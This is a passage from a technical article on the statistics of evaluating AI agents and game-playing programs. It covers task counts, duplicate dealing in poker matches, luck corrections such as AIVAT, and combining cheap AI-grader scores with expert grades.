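| 6 | 466 | 2,796 | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 175 | – | 1.8 points |

An evaluator with 500 tasks can thus detect a 3-point difference with six runs per task, or 6,000 runs across the two agents. Running each agent once on 1,919 tasks would take about a third fewer runs, if that many tasks existed.

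Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine passes to detect a 2-point gain. Their calculation concerns only the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it corresponds to ω² = 0. If ω² is 0.02, nine passes can detect a difference of 2.7 points on similar tasks in general. Comparing six agents in all 15 pairs requires about 80% more tasks, because the Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.94.

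For benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, the normal approximation behind these formulas is less accurate, especially for very small p-values. A permutation test avoids this approximation by randomly reversing the signs of the task differences thousands of times and counting how often the average is at least as large as the one observed.

The number of tasks needed to compare agents varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to check how many tasks would have reproduced most of the full benchmark's conclusions about which agent was better. AppWorld required 15% of its tasks, tau-bench 25%, and SWE-bench Verified 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided, but 35% of its tasks were enough to determine whether two agents differed by more than 10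 points.

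## Duplicate dealing in games and its use for agents

When two agents play against each other, luck that helps one usually hurts the other, so subtracting one score from the other does not remove its effect. In poker, for example, a player with strong cards wins money that the opponent loses. Duplicate dealing cancels much of this luck by playing every deal twice, with the agents swapping seats the second time.

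*A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, by Billings and Kan, describes a match between a program that always matched its opponent's bet and one that always raised. Neither had any advantage, but luck alone put one of them ahead by 2,600 small bets (the basic unit of stakes in this form of poker) after 100,000 hands. With duplicate dealing, each pair of hands would have summed to exactly zero, because neither program ever folds. The better cards therefore always win seven small bets, and the program that wins them loses the same amount when the seats are exchanged.

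### From bridge to poker

Duplicate dealing comes from bridge, a card game between two partnerships. In a team match, each team sends one pair to each of two tables. The organisers lay out the same four hands at both tables, but the team that sits North–South at one table sits East–West at the other. Each team therefore plays the strong cards once and the weak cards once.

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages with betting in between. A player who folds gives up the money already bet. For two programs, A and B, the procedure is:

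1. Fix the order of the cards in every deck in advance.
2. Play the whole series with A in the first seat, and record A's winnings on each deal.
3. Clear both programs' memories.
4. Play the same decks again with the seats exchanged.
5. Average A's two results on each deal, and calculate the standard error from these averages.

A human player cannot complete step 3, because people remember hands they have already played. Matches against people therefore use a team of two. The teammates play separate copies of the program in different rooms, and each holds the cards that the program has in the other room. The result compares the program with the team and gives little information about either person.

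### The gain in precision

Let X₁ and X₂ be A's winnings on the two plays of a deal, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of their average is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Two hands from different deals have ρ = 0, so their average has variance σ²/2. Duplicate dealing needs only 1 + ρ times as many hands for the same precision. At ρ = −0.6, the variance falls from 0.5σ² to 0.2σ², so duplicate dealing needs 40% as many hands. If a single hand has a standard deviation of 5 small bets, a standard error of 5 small bets per 100 hands requires 10,000 independent hands or, at this correlation, 2,000 deals played twice.

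If X₁ = δ + L + e₁ and X₂ = δ − L + e₂, where δ is A's average advantage, L is the value of the cards A holds first, and e₁ and e₂ are all other luck, then L cancels in the average of X₁ and X₂, and −ρ is the share of each result's variance that comes from L. A correlation of ρ = −0.6 therefore means that the value of the cards accounts for 60% of that variance.

Billings and Kan measured the gain from duplicate dealing on 400,000 deals, each played twice by two programs from the University of Alberta. The standard deviation was 4.75 small bets for a single hand and 1.64 for the average of a pair, so the variance was 8.4 times smaller. Averaging two independent hands would have halved the variance anyway, so duplicate dealing itself reduced it by a factor of 4.2, which corresponds to ρ = −0.76. At the better program's lead of 0.11 small bets per hand, reaching significance at the 5% level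 would take about 870 deals played twice, or 1,740 hands, compared with 7,260 ordinary hands.

The analysis has to treat each pair as one observation. At this correlation, counting the two plays as independent hands makes the reported standard error about twice as large as the correct one, which loses the benefit of the design.

### The luck that remains

Duplicate dealing gives both players the same cards, but their play soon differs. Billings and Kan note that once one player folds where the other continues, luck in the remaining cards no longer cancels out. Suppose A folds a weak hand and loses one small bet. B continues with the same hand, the shared cards happen to make it strong, and B wins a large pot. B finishes far ahead on the deal, even though continuing may have been the worse decision.

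Duplicate dealing also leaves in place the players' deliberate randomness. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so even a program that plays against itself will not produce pairs of results that sum to zero. Programs that learn during a match add another difference. Vexbot, an adaptive program in the same experiments, could develop a different style on each side of the cards because each side gave it different hands to learn from.

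Language-model agents vary a great deal between identical runs, which limits the gain from duplicate dealing. If the starting situation accounts for only 20% of the variance, the correlation ρ is −0.2 and duplicate dealing saves a fifth of the hands. The correlation can be positive when some deals suit one agent's style from both seats, and new deals are then a better use of the budget than replays. A small pilot can show which case applies.

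### Polaris against professionals

Programs can replay millions of hands, so competitions between them were the first to benefit from duplicate dealing. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, founded in 2006, has used duplicate matches to compare its entries. In one 2007 event, two Alberta programs finished first and second, with no significant difference between them. The winner had lost to each of the next three programs and came first by taking more money from weak opponents. Measuring each pairing more precisely could not settle whether winning this way made it the best player.

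People play far fewer hands than programs do. In July 2007 Alberta's program Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in four sessions of 500 deals, with one professional on a stage and the other in a hotel room. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275. Together they won by $395, or 39.5 small bets over 3,990 hands. The university said that one or two hands in which Polaris folded and a human continued could account for the whole margin.

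Johanson (2016), a member of the Polaris team, reports a standard deviation for each session. The humans led by 1.0 small bet per 100 hands, and these standard deviations give a standard error of 4.0 and a 95% interval from −6.8 to 8.8. Strong players aim to win more than 5 small bets per 100 hands. The match had only about a 24% chance of detecting an advantage of 5, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the sides were equal.

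The rules declared a winner whenever the two teams finished a session more than 25 small bets apart. The standard error of a session's total was about 80 small bets, so a session between equally good teams would have a declared winner about three times in four. The humans' official record of two wins, one loss and one draw is therefore weak evidence about skill.

Polaris won the 2008 rematch against a team of seven specialists, with three wins, two losses and a draw. The results in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a Polaris lead of 195 small bets over six matches of 500 deals each, or 3.3 per 100 hands. The standard error was about 3.5, so this result was not significant either. Duplicate dealing removed a lot of luck from one match, in which Mark Newhouse won 251.5 small bets from Polaris while his teammate IJay Palansky lost 307.5 with the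 opposite cards. Polaris led that match by 56 small bets, though either player's result alone would have looked decisive.

Johanson's figures for nine of the ten matches imply correlations between −0.71 and −0.80, about the same as in matches between two programs. The cancellation was this strong even though human teammates play in different styles (Eslami was aggressive and Laak cautious) and Polaris switched between five strategies during play in 2008, so its two copies could behave differently. Duplicate dealing worked as well as could be expected, but the matches were still too short to be conclusive. Polaris came out ahead in both years in Johanson's later analysis, which also corrected for luck within each hand.

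### Claudico and Libratus

The next matches used no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals played in pairs with opposite cards, as in the Polaris matches. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. The paper describes this result as on the edge of statistical significance.

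Claudico's developers called this a statistical tie. Poker players objected, since professionals regard such a margin as huge. The match fell short of the usual standard for showing that the humans were better, but it also gave no evidence that the two sides were equal, as "tie" suggests. A result on the edge of significance is about twice its standard error, so the 95% interval ran from roughly 0 to 18 big blinds per 100 hands, and values near 9 fitted the data best. Even if the sides were exactly equal, a match with the same noise per hand would need about 6.5 million hands to show that they were within 1 big blind per 100 hands of each other.

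Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played four professionals in 2017, again with mirrored cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) cites the match as an example of how much time and money it takes to test against experts. Play ran from morning to evening for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. If each hand was as noisy as in Claudico's match, the standard error was about 3.8, and the lead was nearly four times that.

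A small bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind, so the table gives all four results in the same unit. The last two standard errors are the rough estimates above.

| Match | Hands | Winner | Margin per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 3,990 | Humans | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 6,000 | Program | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | Humans | 9 | 4.6 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | Program | 14.7 | 3.8 |

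Libratus had a larger margin than Polaris and played 20 to 30 times as many hands. Duplicate dealing made each hand more informative, but it did not remove the need for 20 days of play.

### Exchanging roles in tests of AI agents

Evaluators can apply the same design whenever two agents compete from unequal positions. In chess, White has the advantage of the first move, so the agents play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. The choice of openings matters because if White wins both games from a lopsided opening, each agent scores one point and the pair gives no information about which is better.

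In a negotiation test, the agents play twice, swapping the buyer's and seller's instructions. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $8,000 for a car and a buyer will pay no more than $10,000. In the first play, agent A sells to B for $9,400, so A gains $1,400 and B $600. In the second, B sells to A for $9,200, so B gains $1,200 and A $800. Over both plays A leads by $400, or $200 per negotiation. Its $800 lead in the first play came mostly from the seller's advantage. Unlike poker, a negotiation can leave both sides with nothing if they fail to agree, so the evaluator should analyse the difference between the agents' gains instead of A's gains alone.

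In a cybersecurity test, A attacks a network that B defends, and then B attacks an identical copy that A defends. As a rough model, let an attack's chance of success be the attacker's skill a, minus the defender's skill d, plus the network's weakness v. The difference between the two success rates is

(a_A − d_B + v) − (a_B − d_A + v) = (a_A + d_A) − (a_B + d_B).

The effect of the network's weakness cancels out, but the result combines skill at attack and defence. Agent A could win by defending well even if it is the weaker attacker. That is acceptable in a tournament, but a dangerous-capability evaluation is usually meant to measure only attacking skill. For that, both agents should attack the same networks against the same fixed defender.

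All these designs need an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly, including the chance events that occur later in the run. They also need agents that carry nothing over from the first play. An agent that has attacked a network knows which weaknesses to repair when it defends, and one that has played the buyer knows the buyer's limit when it plays the seller. Clearing the conversation does not prevent this if the agent can still read its old notes, files or logs. The safest arrangement is to run fresh copies of both agents in separate copies of the environment, like the two rooms of the Polaris matches.

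When a fault spoils one play of a duplicated deal, the evaluator has to discard the other play as well. The organisers of the 2007 match removed five deals from both rooms, four for technical faults and one because Laak had folded by clicking the wrong button. Removing Laak's deal kept his mistake from counting against the human team. When margins are this small, evaluators should set the rules for discarding deals before play begins.

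In some tests, the agents have no roles to exchange because each one faces the same outside opponent. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models expert-written poker guidance and tested them against GTOWizard, a leading poker program. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 ± 2.1 big blinds per 100 hands, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 ± 2.9 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.7 ± 6.4. These margins already include a correction for luck by AIVAT, which the next section explains. Even so, the gap of 2.3 between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is smaller than its combined margin of 3.6, so their order remains uncertain.

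If every model plays the same decks from the same seats, the evaluator can still pair the models by deal, as benchmarks pair agents by task. Shared decks and a correction such as AIVAT remove some of the same luck, but using both can reduce the variance further. In Billings and Kan's match between programs, adding a luck correction that predates AIVAT to duplicate dealing reduced the standard deviation of a pair from 1.64 to 1.18 small bets, which roughly halved the number of deals required.

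## Subtracting luck from game results with control variates

Duplicate dealing cancels luck by replaying each deal. An evaluator can instead estimate how lucky a single play was and subtract that amount from the result. This measure of luck, called a control variate, must be correlated with the score and have a known average. In poker, the strength of the cards is a natural choice, because strong cards usually bring larger winnings and their average strength can be calculated from the composition of the deck.

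### The best coefficient

Let v be the result of one hand and w a measure of its luck with a known average ω. The corrected result is

v̂ = v − c(w − ω),

where the constant c sets the size of the correction. Since w − ω averages to zero, v̂ has the same average as v whatever c is, so the correction adds no bias. The variance becomes

Var(v̂) = Var(v) + c²Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best coefficient, c* = Cov(v, w)/Var(w). With this coefficient,

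Var(v̂) = Var(v) − Cov(v, w)²/Var(w) = (1 − ρ²)Var(v),

where ρ is the correlation between v and w. The factor 1 − ρ² falls slowly at first. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, 0.9 removes 81%, and a tenfold reduction requires about 0.95.

Suppose a player wins 10 chips after a good deal and loses 8 after a bad one, and the two deals are equally likely. The average is 1 chip, but every hand is 9 chips away from it. If an evaluator guesses that a good deal is worth 9 and a bad deal −9, and subtracts the guess from each result, both hands give 1. A poor guess of ±5 gives 5 and −3. The average is still 1, and the variance falls from 81 to 16, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many hands. A wild guess of ±20 gives −10 and 12, which also average 1, but the variance is 121, higher than with no correction.

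The best coefficient corrects a guess that has the wrong scale. For the guess of ±5, the covariance is 45 and Var(w) is 25, so c* = 1.8, which rescales the guess to ±9. The poker methods below set c = 1 and rely on good guesses.

### From the luck of the cards to the players' choices

A poker hand contains several chance events, and each one can have its own correction. For this the evaluator needs a value function, a rule that estimates how much a player can expect to win from any situation. Suppose a chance event has possible outcomes a with probabilities p(a), and the value function assigns them values u(a). If the outcome is o, the correction is

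Σ p(a)u(a) − u(o),

the average value before the event minus the value after it. If a new card raises a player's expected winnings from 2 chips to 12, the correction is −10. The evaluator adds the corrections for all the chance events in a hand to the chips the player won.

DIVAT, the luck correction that Billings and Kan combined with duplicate dealing, works this way. It needs a strategy for every player and gets its values by playing those strategies against each other. MIVAT, which White and Bowling published in 2009, accepts any value function, including one learned from past hands. Kim and Sandholm report that White and Bowling reduced the standard deviation by up to 62% in two-player limit hold'em, 23% in two-player no-limit and 18% in six-player limit. The number of hands required is proportional to the variance, so these reductions cut it to 14%, 59% and 67% of the original number.

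Imaginary observations, a method from 2008, exploit the fact that an opponent cannot see a program's private cards. The opponent would have acted the same way if the program had held other cards and made the same visible moves. An evaluator who knows the program's strategy can therefore calculate, from one hand, what would have happened with every other holding. The score is the average payoff over these holdings,

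Σ π(z)v(z) / Σ π(z),

where v(z) is the payoff with holding z, and π(z) is the probability of being dealt z and then acting as the program did. The opponent's probabilities are the same in every term and cancel, so the evaluator does not need to know the opponent's strategy.

Suppose a program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. It always bets the strong hand and bluffs with the weak one half the time. It bets, the opponent calls, and the program wins 4 chips with the strong hand, where it would have lost 4 with the weak one. Given the bet, the probability of the strong hand is 2/3, so the score is 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 chips, whichever hand the program actually held. The method also covers moves that would have ended the hand. If the program called but would have folded a fifth of the time, the evaluator can include the fold because it knows exactly how many chips folding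 would have lost. According to Kim and Sandholm, the average is certain to be unbiased only when the evaluator has full information, which in poker includes the cards of players who folded.

None of these methods corrects for a program's random choices while the hand continues, such as a bluff that happens to be well timed. AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, treats each choice by a player with a known strategy as another chance event. Suppose a program bets 30% of the time and checks 70%, and the value function estimates that betting is worth 3 chips and checking −1. The average value before the choice is 0.2. AIVAT subtracts the value of the chosen action from the result and adds this average. If the program bets and eventually wins 5 chips, the corrected result is 5 − 3 + 0.2 = 2.2. If it checks and loses 2, the corrected result is −2 + 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The average over both choices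 is 0.1 chips with or without the correction, but the correction reduces the gap between the two results from 7 chips to 3.

A full AIVAT calculation has these steps:

1. Choose the value function before the match.
2. Record all cards and actions in each hand.
3. Average the final payoff over the hands that the known player could have held.
4. For each chance event and each choice by the known player, calculate the average value before it minus the value after it. Average both over the possible holdings at that point.
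5. Add these corrections to the figure from step 3.
6. Calculate the mean and standard error from the corrected results.

AIVAT reduces to MIVAT if the evaluator knows no player's strategy. If the evaluator knows every player's strategy and has a perfect value function, every hand gives the same corrected result, so the variance is zero.

### Why the corrections average to zero

At any one event, outcome a occurs with probability p(a), so u(o) averages Σ p(a)u(a) over many repetitions. The correction is the difference between u(o) and this average, so it averages to zero however bad the values are. This holds whenever play reaches the event, whatever happened earlier in the hand. The sum of the corrections in a hand therefore also averages to zero, even though different hands contain different events. Burch and colleagues prove the same for AIVAT, where the correction averages over possible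 holdings and the opponent's unknown probabilities again cancel.

The argument holds only if the probabilities p(a) are the true ones and the values do not depend on which outcome occurred. An evaluator can meet the second condition by fixing the value function in advance. The quality of the values then affects only the variance. Players also cannot improve their expected score by adapting their play to the method, because the corrected average always equals their true average winnings.

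### Tests on small and large games

Burch and colleagues compared the methods in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and in Leduc hold'em, a small research game with one private card per player and one shared card. The table gives the standard deviation per game, in chips. AIVAT here uses one player's strategy.

| Method | Leduc, program against itself | Leduc, against random calls and raises | No-limit, program against itself | No-limit, against a stronger program |
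|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 3.51 | 5.76 | 25.96 | 26.31 |
| MIVAT | 2.33 | 4.41 | 21.29 | 21.55 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 1.93 | 4.30 | 16.07 | 16.05 |
| AIVAT | 0.006 | 1.44 | 8.10 | 8.30 |

The first column is a best case because the values came from the same strategy's games against itself. AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation there. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the values no longer fitted the play, and the reduction was 75%. Giving AIVAT the random player's strategy as well raised the standard deviation from 1.44 to 1.78 chips, probably because the additional corrections relied on values based on play against a sensible opponent.

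In no-limit hold'em, the value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game and could not distinguish most card situations. AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by 68%, equivalent to playing ten times as many hands. MIVAT with imaginary observations was equivalent to playing 2.6 times as many hands. In the last column, the weaker program lost about 5.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Showing that loss at the 5% significance level would take about 221,000 hands using chip results alone and 22,000 using AIVAT.

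### DeepStack and Pluribus

In late 2016, the no-limit program DeepStack, built by a team that included most of AIVAT's inventors, played professionals recruited by the International Federation of Poker. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation in that match by 85%, so reaching the same conclusion took 44 times fewer hands. The match was the first statistically significant victory by a program over professionals in no-limit hold'em. Some results against individual players were significant after a few hours of play, while for Libratus, with simpler corrections, it took 20 days to get a result against its four opponents combined. The same group also obtained significant results from as few as 28 matches in a series of tournaments between programs and people.

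The reduction was larger than the 68% in the earlier tests, probably because DeepStack had a better value function. DeepStack chooses its moves with the help of neural networks that estimate the value of positions (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

Correcting for luck changed the estimated result for Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, from a loss to a win. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8, according to Kim and Sandholm's analysis of the published hands. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) corrected the result with a version of AIVAT for more than two players and reported a win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 and a one-tailed p-value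 of 0.028.

The two results are compatible, because a program with a true advantage of 4.8 would still lose chips over 10,000 such hands about 29% of the time. The corrected result is only moderately strong evidence. Its two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 9.7, so the victory is significant only because the test was one-tailed. A one-tailed test is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand, but it requires less evidence to declare a win.

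The professionals also played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000. Including those hands would have raised the corrected rate to 5.1. Brown and Sandholm were right to leave them out, because an evaluator who can choose when to stop can stop when the results look favourable.

AIVAT could not rank the professionals in this experiment. Their strategies were unknown, and Pluribus played little part in most of their hands, so the method could always correct only for the luck of the cards. Brown and Sandholm used a simpler correction for individual scores, subtracting the expected value of the cards dealt. The professionals earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their corrected results.

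In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The evaluators combined AIVAT with a form of duplicate dealing, in which they replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result. The copy's result averages to zero because it plays against identical programs. If the professional and the copy both folded in the first betting round after the same sequence of actions, the hand counted as zero. Together the professionals lost 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.014. Individually, Elias's loss of 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands was significant (p = 0.033), and Ferguson's loss of 2.5 was not (p = 0.106).

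All these p-values rest on the assumption that hands are independent. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that people may adapt as they play, although Pluribus itself does not adapt to its opponents.

### Value functions fitted to the results

The proof that corrections average to zero fails if the evaluator chooses the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this in May 2026 on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. They did not have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards. They used a computer to adjust the value of every situation that arose in the data or could have arisen in its place.

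When Kim and Sandholm had the computer make the variance as small as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors between 2.5 and 11.3. Poker players regard a win rate of 10 as immense, and the players cannot all win. Kim and Sandholm then had the computer make each player's test statistic as high or as low as possible. For every player, one value function gave apparent proof of winning and another gave apparent proof of losing. Every result was more than 19 standard errors from zero, where 2 is normally enough to call a result significant.

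Suppose the data consist of a single hand, in which a player gets the good deal from the earlier example and wins 10 chips. After seeing the result, the evaluator sets the value of a good deal to −90 and of a bad deal to 0. The average value is −45, so the correction is −45 − (−90) = 45, and the player appears to have won 55 chips. Over many hands, corrections of −45 for bad deals would cancel this, but the data contain no bad deal. In a game as large as poker, most situations occur once or never in the data, so the evaluator can always assign the compensating corrections to unobserved situations.

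Kim and Sandholm know of no published result that relied on such a function, and they say the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They advise finalizing the value function before looking at the evaluation data. If no other hands exist to learn from, the evaluator can split the data into ten parts and value the hands in each part with a function fitted to the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did in their next experiment.

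### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Some values are more reliable than others, since a function learned from past hands knows little about rare situations. Kim and Sandholm use this to reduce the variance further. A corrected result is a sum of value estimates u(h), each multiplied by a known coefficient c(h), plus a constant. If the model that supplies the estimates also gives their variances and covariances, collected in a matrix Σ, the uncertainty that they pass on to the result is

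Var(v̂) = cᵀΣc.

The evaluator then averages the hands with weights of 1/Var(v̂), so that poorly understood hands count for less.

Unequal weights can introduce bias. Suppose a program wins 1 big blind in four hands out of five and loses 5 in the fifth, for an average loss of 0.2. If the losing hands are harder to value and each receives a quarter of the weight of a winning hand, the weighted average is a gain of 0.65. In large samples the bias equals the covariance between the weights and the corrected results, divided by the average weight.

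The table gives Kim and Sandholm's results for Pluribus in big blinds per 100 hands. Gaussian process regression and Bayesian ridge regression are two ways to learn values and their uncertainty.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | −7.0 | 8.8 | – |
| MIVAT, White and Bowling's value function | −9.8 | 8.5 | – |
| MIVAT, Gaussian process, equal weights | −2.5 | 9.9 | – |
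| MIVAT, Gaussian process, unequal weights | −2.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| MIVAT, Bayesian ridge, equal weights | −8.0 | 8.3 | – |
| MIVAT, Bayesian ridge, unequal weights | 0.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| AIVAT, with Pluribus's strategy | 4.8 | 2.5 | – |

With the Gaussian process, unequal weights cut the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5, which corresponds to 43% fewer hands for the same precision. This is the paper's headline result, but the comparison is with a poor baseline. With equal weights, that value function did worse than no correction, because computing limits restricted its training to 1,000 hands at a time. With unequal weights, it needs 27% fewer hands than simply counting chips and 22% fewer than White and Bowling's function.

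With Bayesian ridge, the estimated bias of 8.0 is larger than the standard error of 7.4. Combining the two gives a typical error of √(7.4² + 8.0²) = 10.9, which is worse than the 8.3 for equal weights. A third model gave nearly identical figures. Kim and Sandholm argue that all three models should be free of this bias because their uncertainty estimates depend on the situation and not on the payoff. But the weights still correlate with the results when situations that are harder to value are also worse for the player, as in the example above.

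Knowing Pluribus's strategy reduced the standard error far more than any refinement of the value function did. It brought the standard error down to 2.5, a third of the lowest figure achieved without it.

### Language models against a poker program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that lets any agent play GTOWizard, the opponent in the PokerSkill tests, and receive an AIVAT score. AIVAT uses GTOWizard's known strategy and needs only the moves from the language model, so it works even for models whose internal probabilities are secret.

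Each model played 5,000 hands against a program that its makers call superhuman. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the hands that the program could have held reduces this to 5.5. Correcting for the luck of the cards subtracts another 9.6, and correcting for the luck of the program's random choices subtracts 13.8. The corrected result is a loss of 17.8, with a standard error of 3.7. The same corrections change Claude Opus 4.6's result from a gain of 20.9 to a loss of 20.4. Counting only chips would have put both models ahead of the program, when both were clearly losing to it.

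The ± margins in the benchmark's main results can't all be compared directly, because GPT-5.4's margin of 3.7 is one standard error, while Claude Opus 4.6's margin of 8.6 is about two.

Sources disagree about how many hands the correction saves. Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT needs a tenth as many hands, which would make 5,000 corrected hands equivalent to 50,000 uncorrected ones. In the PokerSkill paper, Li and colleagues put the factor at about 30, or 150,000 uncorrected hands, but don't show how they got it. The benchmark's own figures are closer to 30. For the nine best language models, the uncorrected and corrected scores typically differed by 23 big blinds per 100 hands, and the corrected score had a typical standard error of 4.3. If the correction removed luck efficiently, these figures imply a factor of about 29, though nine matches are too few to rule out a factor half as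 large.

The saving is large at either factor. For GPT-5.4, the 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. Li and colleagues calculate that 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each configuration in their tests.

The correction allowed Li and colleagues to measure whether their poker guidance helped. Without the guidance, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 according to the benchmark. The guidance reduced these losses by 7.5, 8.3 and 12.4, respectively. Based on the published standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are statistically significant, at about 2.3 standard errors each, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is not. A program that followed the written rules without a language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 without guidance. Without the correction,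 5,000 hands would have been too few to detect differences of this size.

Even a precise score measures play against only one opponent. GTOWizard plays a fixed strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and it does not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will still break even on average against an opponent who chooses at random. Provost and colleagues point out that the benchmark may similarly miss predictable habits that a human expert would exploit.

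### What software and cybersecurity tasks lack

Schmid, one of AIVAT's inventors, notes that the method can evaluate any game, not just poker. Software and cybersecurity tasks usually lack the information AIVAT needs.

The first difficulty is that the correction requires the probabilities of chance events. The composition of the deck determines the probability of every card, but nobody knows exactly how often a package server will time out or an administrator will notice an intrusion. Suppose that good deals in the earlier example occur 40% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 50%. The true average is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8 chips. With the guess of ±9, every corrected result is still 1, so the variance is zero and the evaluator would report a certain gain of 1 chip when the player loses 0.8 chips on average.

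Much of the run variance also comes from the model's random choice of tokens. AIVAT could in principle correct for these choices as it does for a poker program's. The evaluator would need a value for each alternative and its probability, which outside evaluators often cannot obtain. Accounting for every alternative is also harder for an agent, whose next action may be a hundred lines of code, than for a poker program, which chooses among a few bets.

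A reliable value function is just as hard to find. A poker program can play itself millions of times to learn what a position is worth. For a half-finished repair or a partly compromised network, an evaluator might ask another model to estimate the chance of success. If the probabilities of the random events are right, a bad estimate fixed in advance doesn't bias the result, but it can increase the variance, as the guess of ±20 did. If no quantity has a known average, the evaluator may be able to estimate one from many cheap measurements, such as an AI grader's scores, as the next section explains.

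Simulated environments are an exception when the evaluator creates the chance events. In Sakib's simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault, suppose the evaluator guesses in advance that each fault lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The correction is 0.2 × 0.75 = +0.15 after a fault and −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05 after a call without one, so the corrections average to zero across calls. An agent that makes ten eligible calls and meets four faults gets a correction of 4 × 0.15 − 6 × 0.05 = +0.3. Correcting for each call is safer than comparing the total number of faults with a fixed average, because the total also depends on how many calls the agent makes. Faults explained about half of the variance for Sakib's trained agents, so even a perfect correction would only about halve the number of runs required.

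## Using cheap scores to sharpen expensive ones

Evaluators of software agents can often score every run cheaply but can afford accurate scores for only a few. An AI grader can mark thousands of reports that experts would need weeks to read. A smaller model's result on a task gives some indication of how a larger model will do, and an agent's progress in the first hour gives some indication of how an eight-hour run will end. With enough cheap scores, evaluators can estimate their average closely and use them as a control variate for the expensive ones.

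### The estimator

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each. An AI grader scores every run and passes 640 of them. Experts grade a random 100 of the same runs, with these results:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 55 | 11 |
| AI grader fails | 3 | 31 |

The estimate is the cheap average over all runs plus the average gap between the two scores on the doubly graded runs:

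θ̂ = c̄(all) + [ȳ − c̄(sample)] = 64% + (58% − 66%) = 56%.

Here c̄ is the AI grader's average and ȳ is the experts'. The grader's scores are about 8 points too high, and the second term removes this bias. The experts' grades alone would give 58%, which is probably a little high. The grader passed 66% of the sample but only 64% of all runs, so the sample seems to contain a slightly larger share of good runs than the full set.

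Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) notes that an equivalent method dates from 2018. That version improved efficiency by only about 10%, because the automatic scores of the time were poor.

With a weak grader, the full correction can add more noise than it removes. The tuned form of the method therefore scales it by a constant λ:

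θ̂ = ȳ − λ[c̄(sample) − c̄(all)].

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic form, and λ = 0 ignores the grader. As with other control variates, the best value is Cov(y, c)/Var(c), which is 0.75 in the example and gives an estimate of 56.5%. With n expert grades among N runs and a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the standard error is

SE = √(Var(y)/n × [1 − (1 − n/N)ρ²]).

The correlation in the example is 0.72, so the standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the basic form and 4.9 for the experts' grades alone. Experts would have to grade about 185 runs to reach the same precision without the AI grader. The variance falls slightly less than the factor 1 − ρ² from the previous section implies, because the average of the 1,000 AI grades is itself an estimate.

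The next table gives the number of ordinary expert grades that 100 are worth at other correlations, assuming the two scores have equal variance.

| Correlation | Basic form, 1,000 runs | Tuned form, 1,000 runs | Tuned form, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 156 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 369 | 526 |

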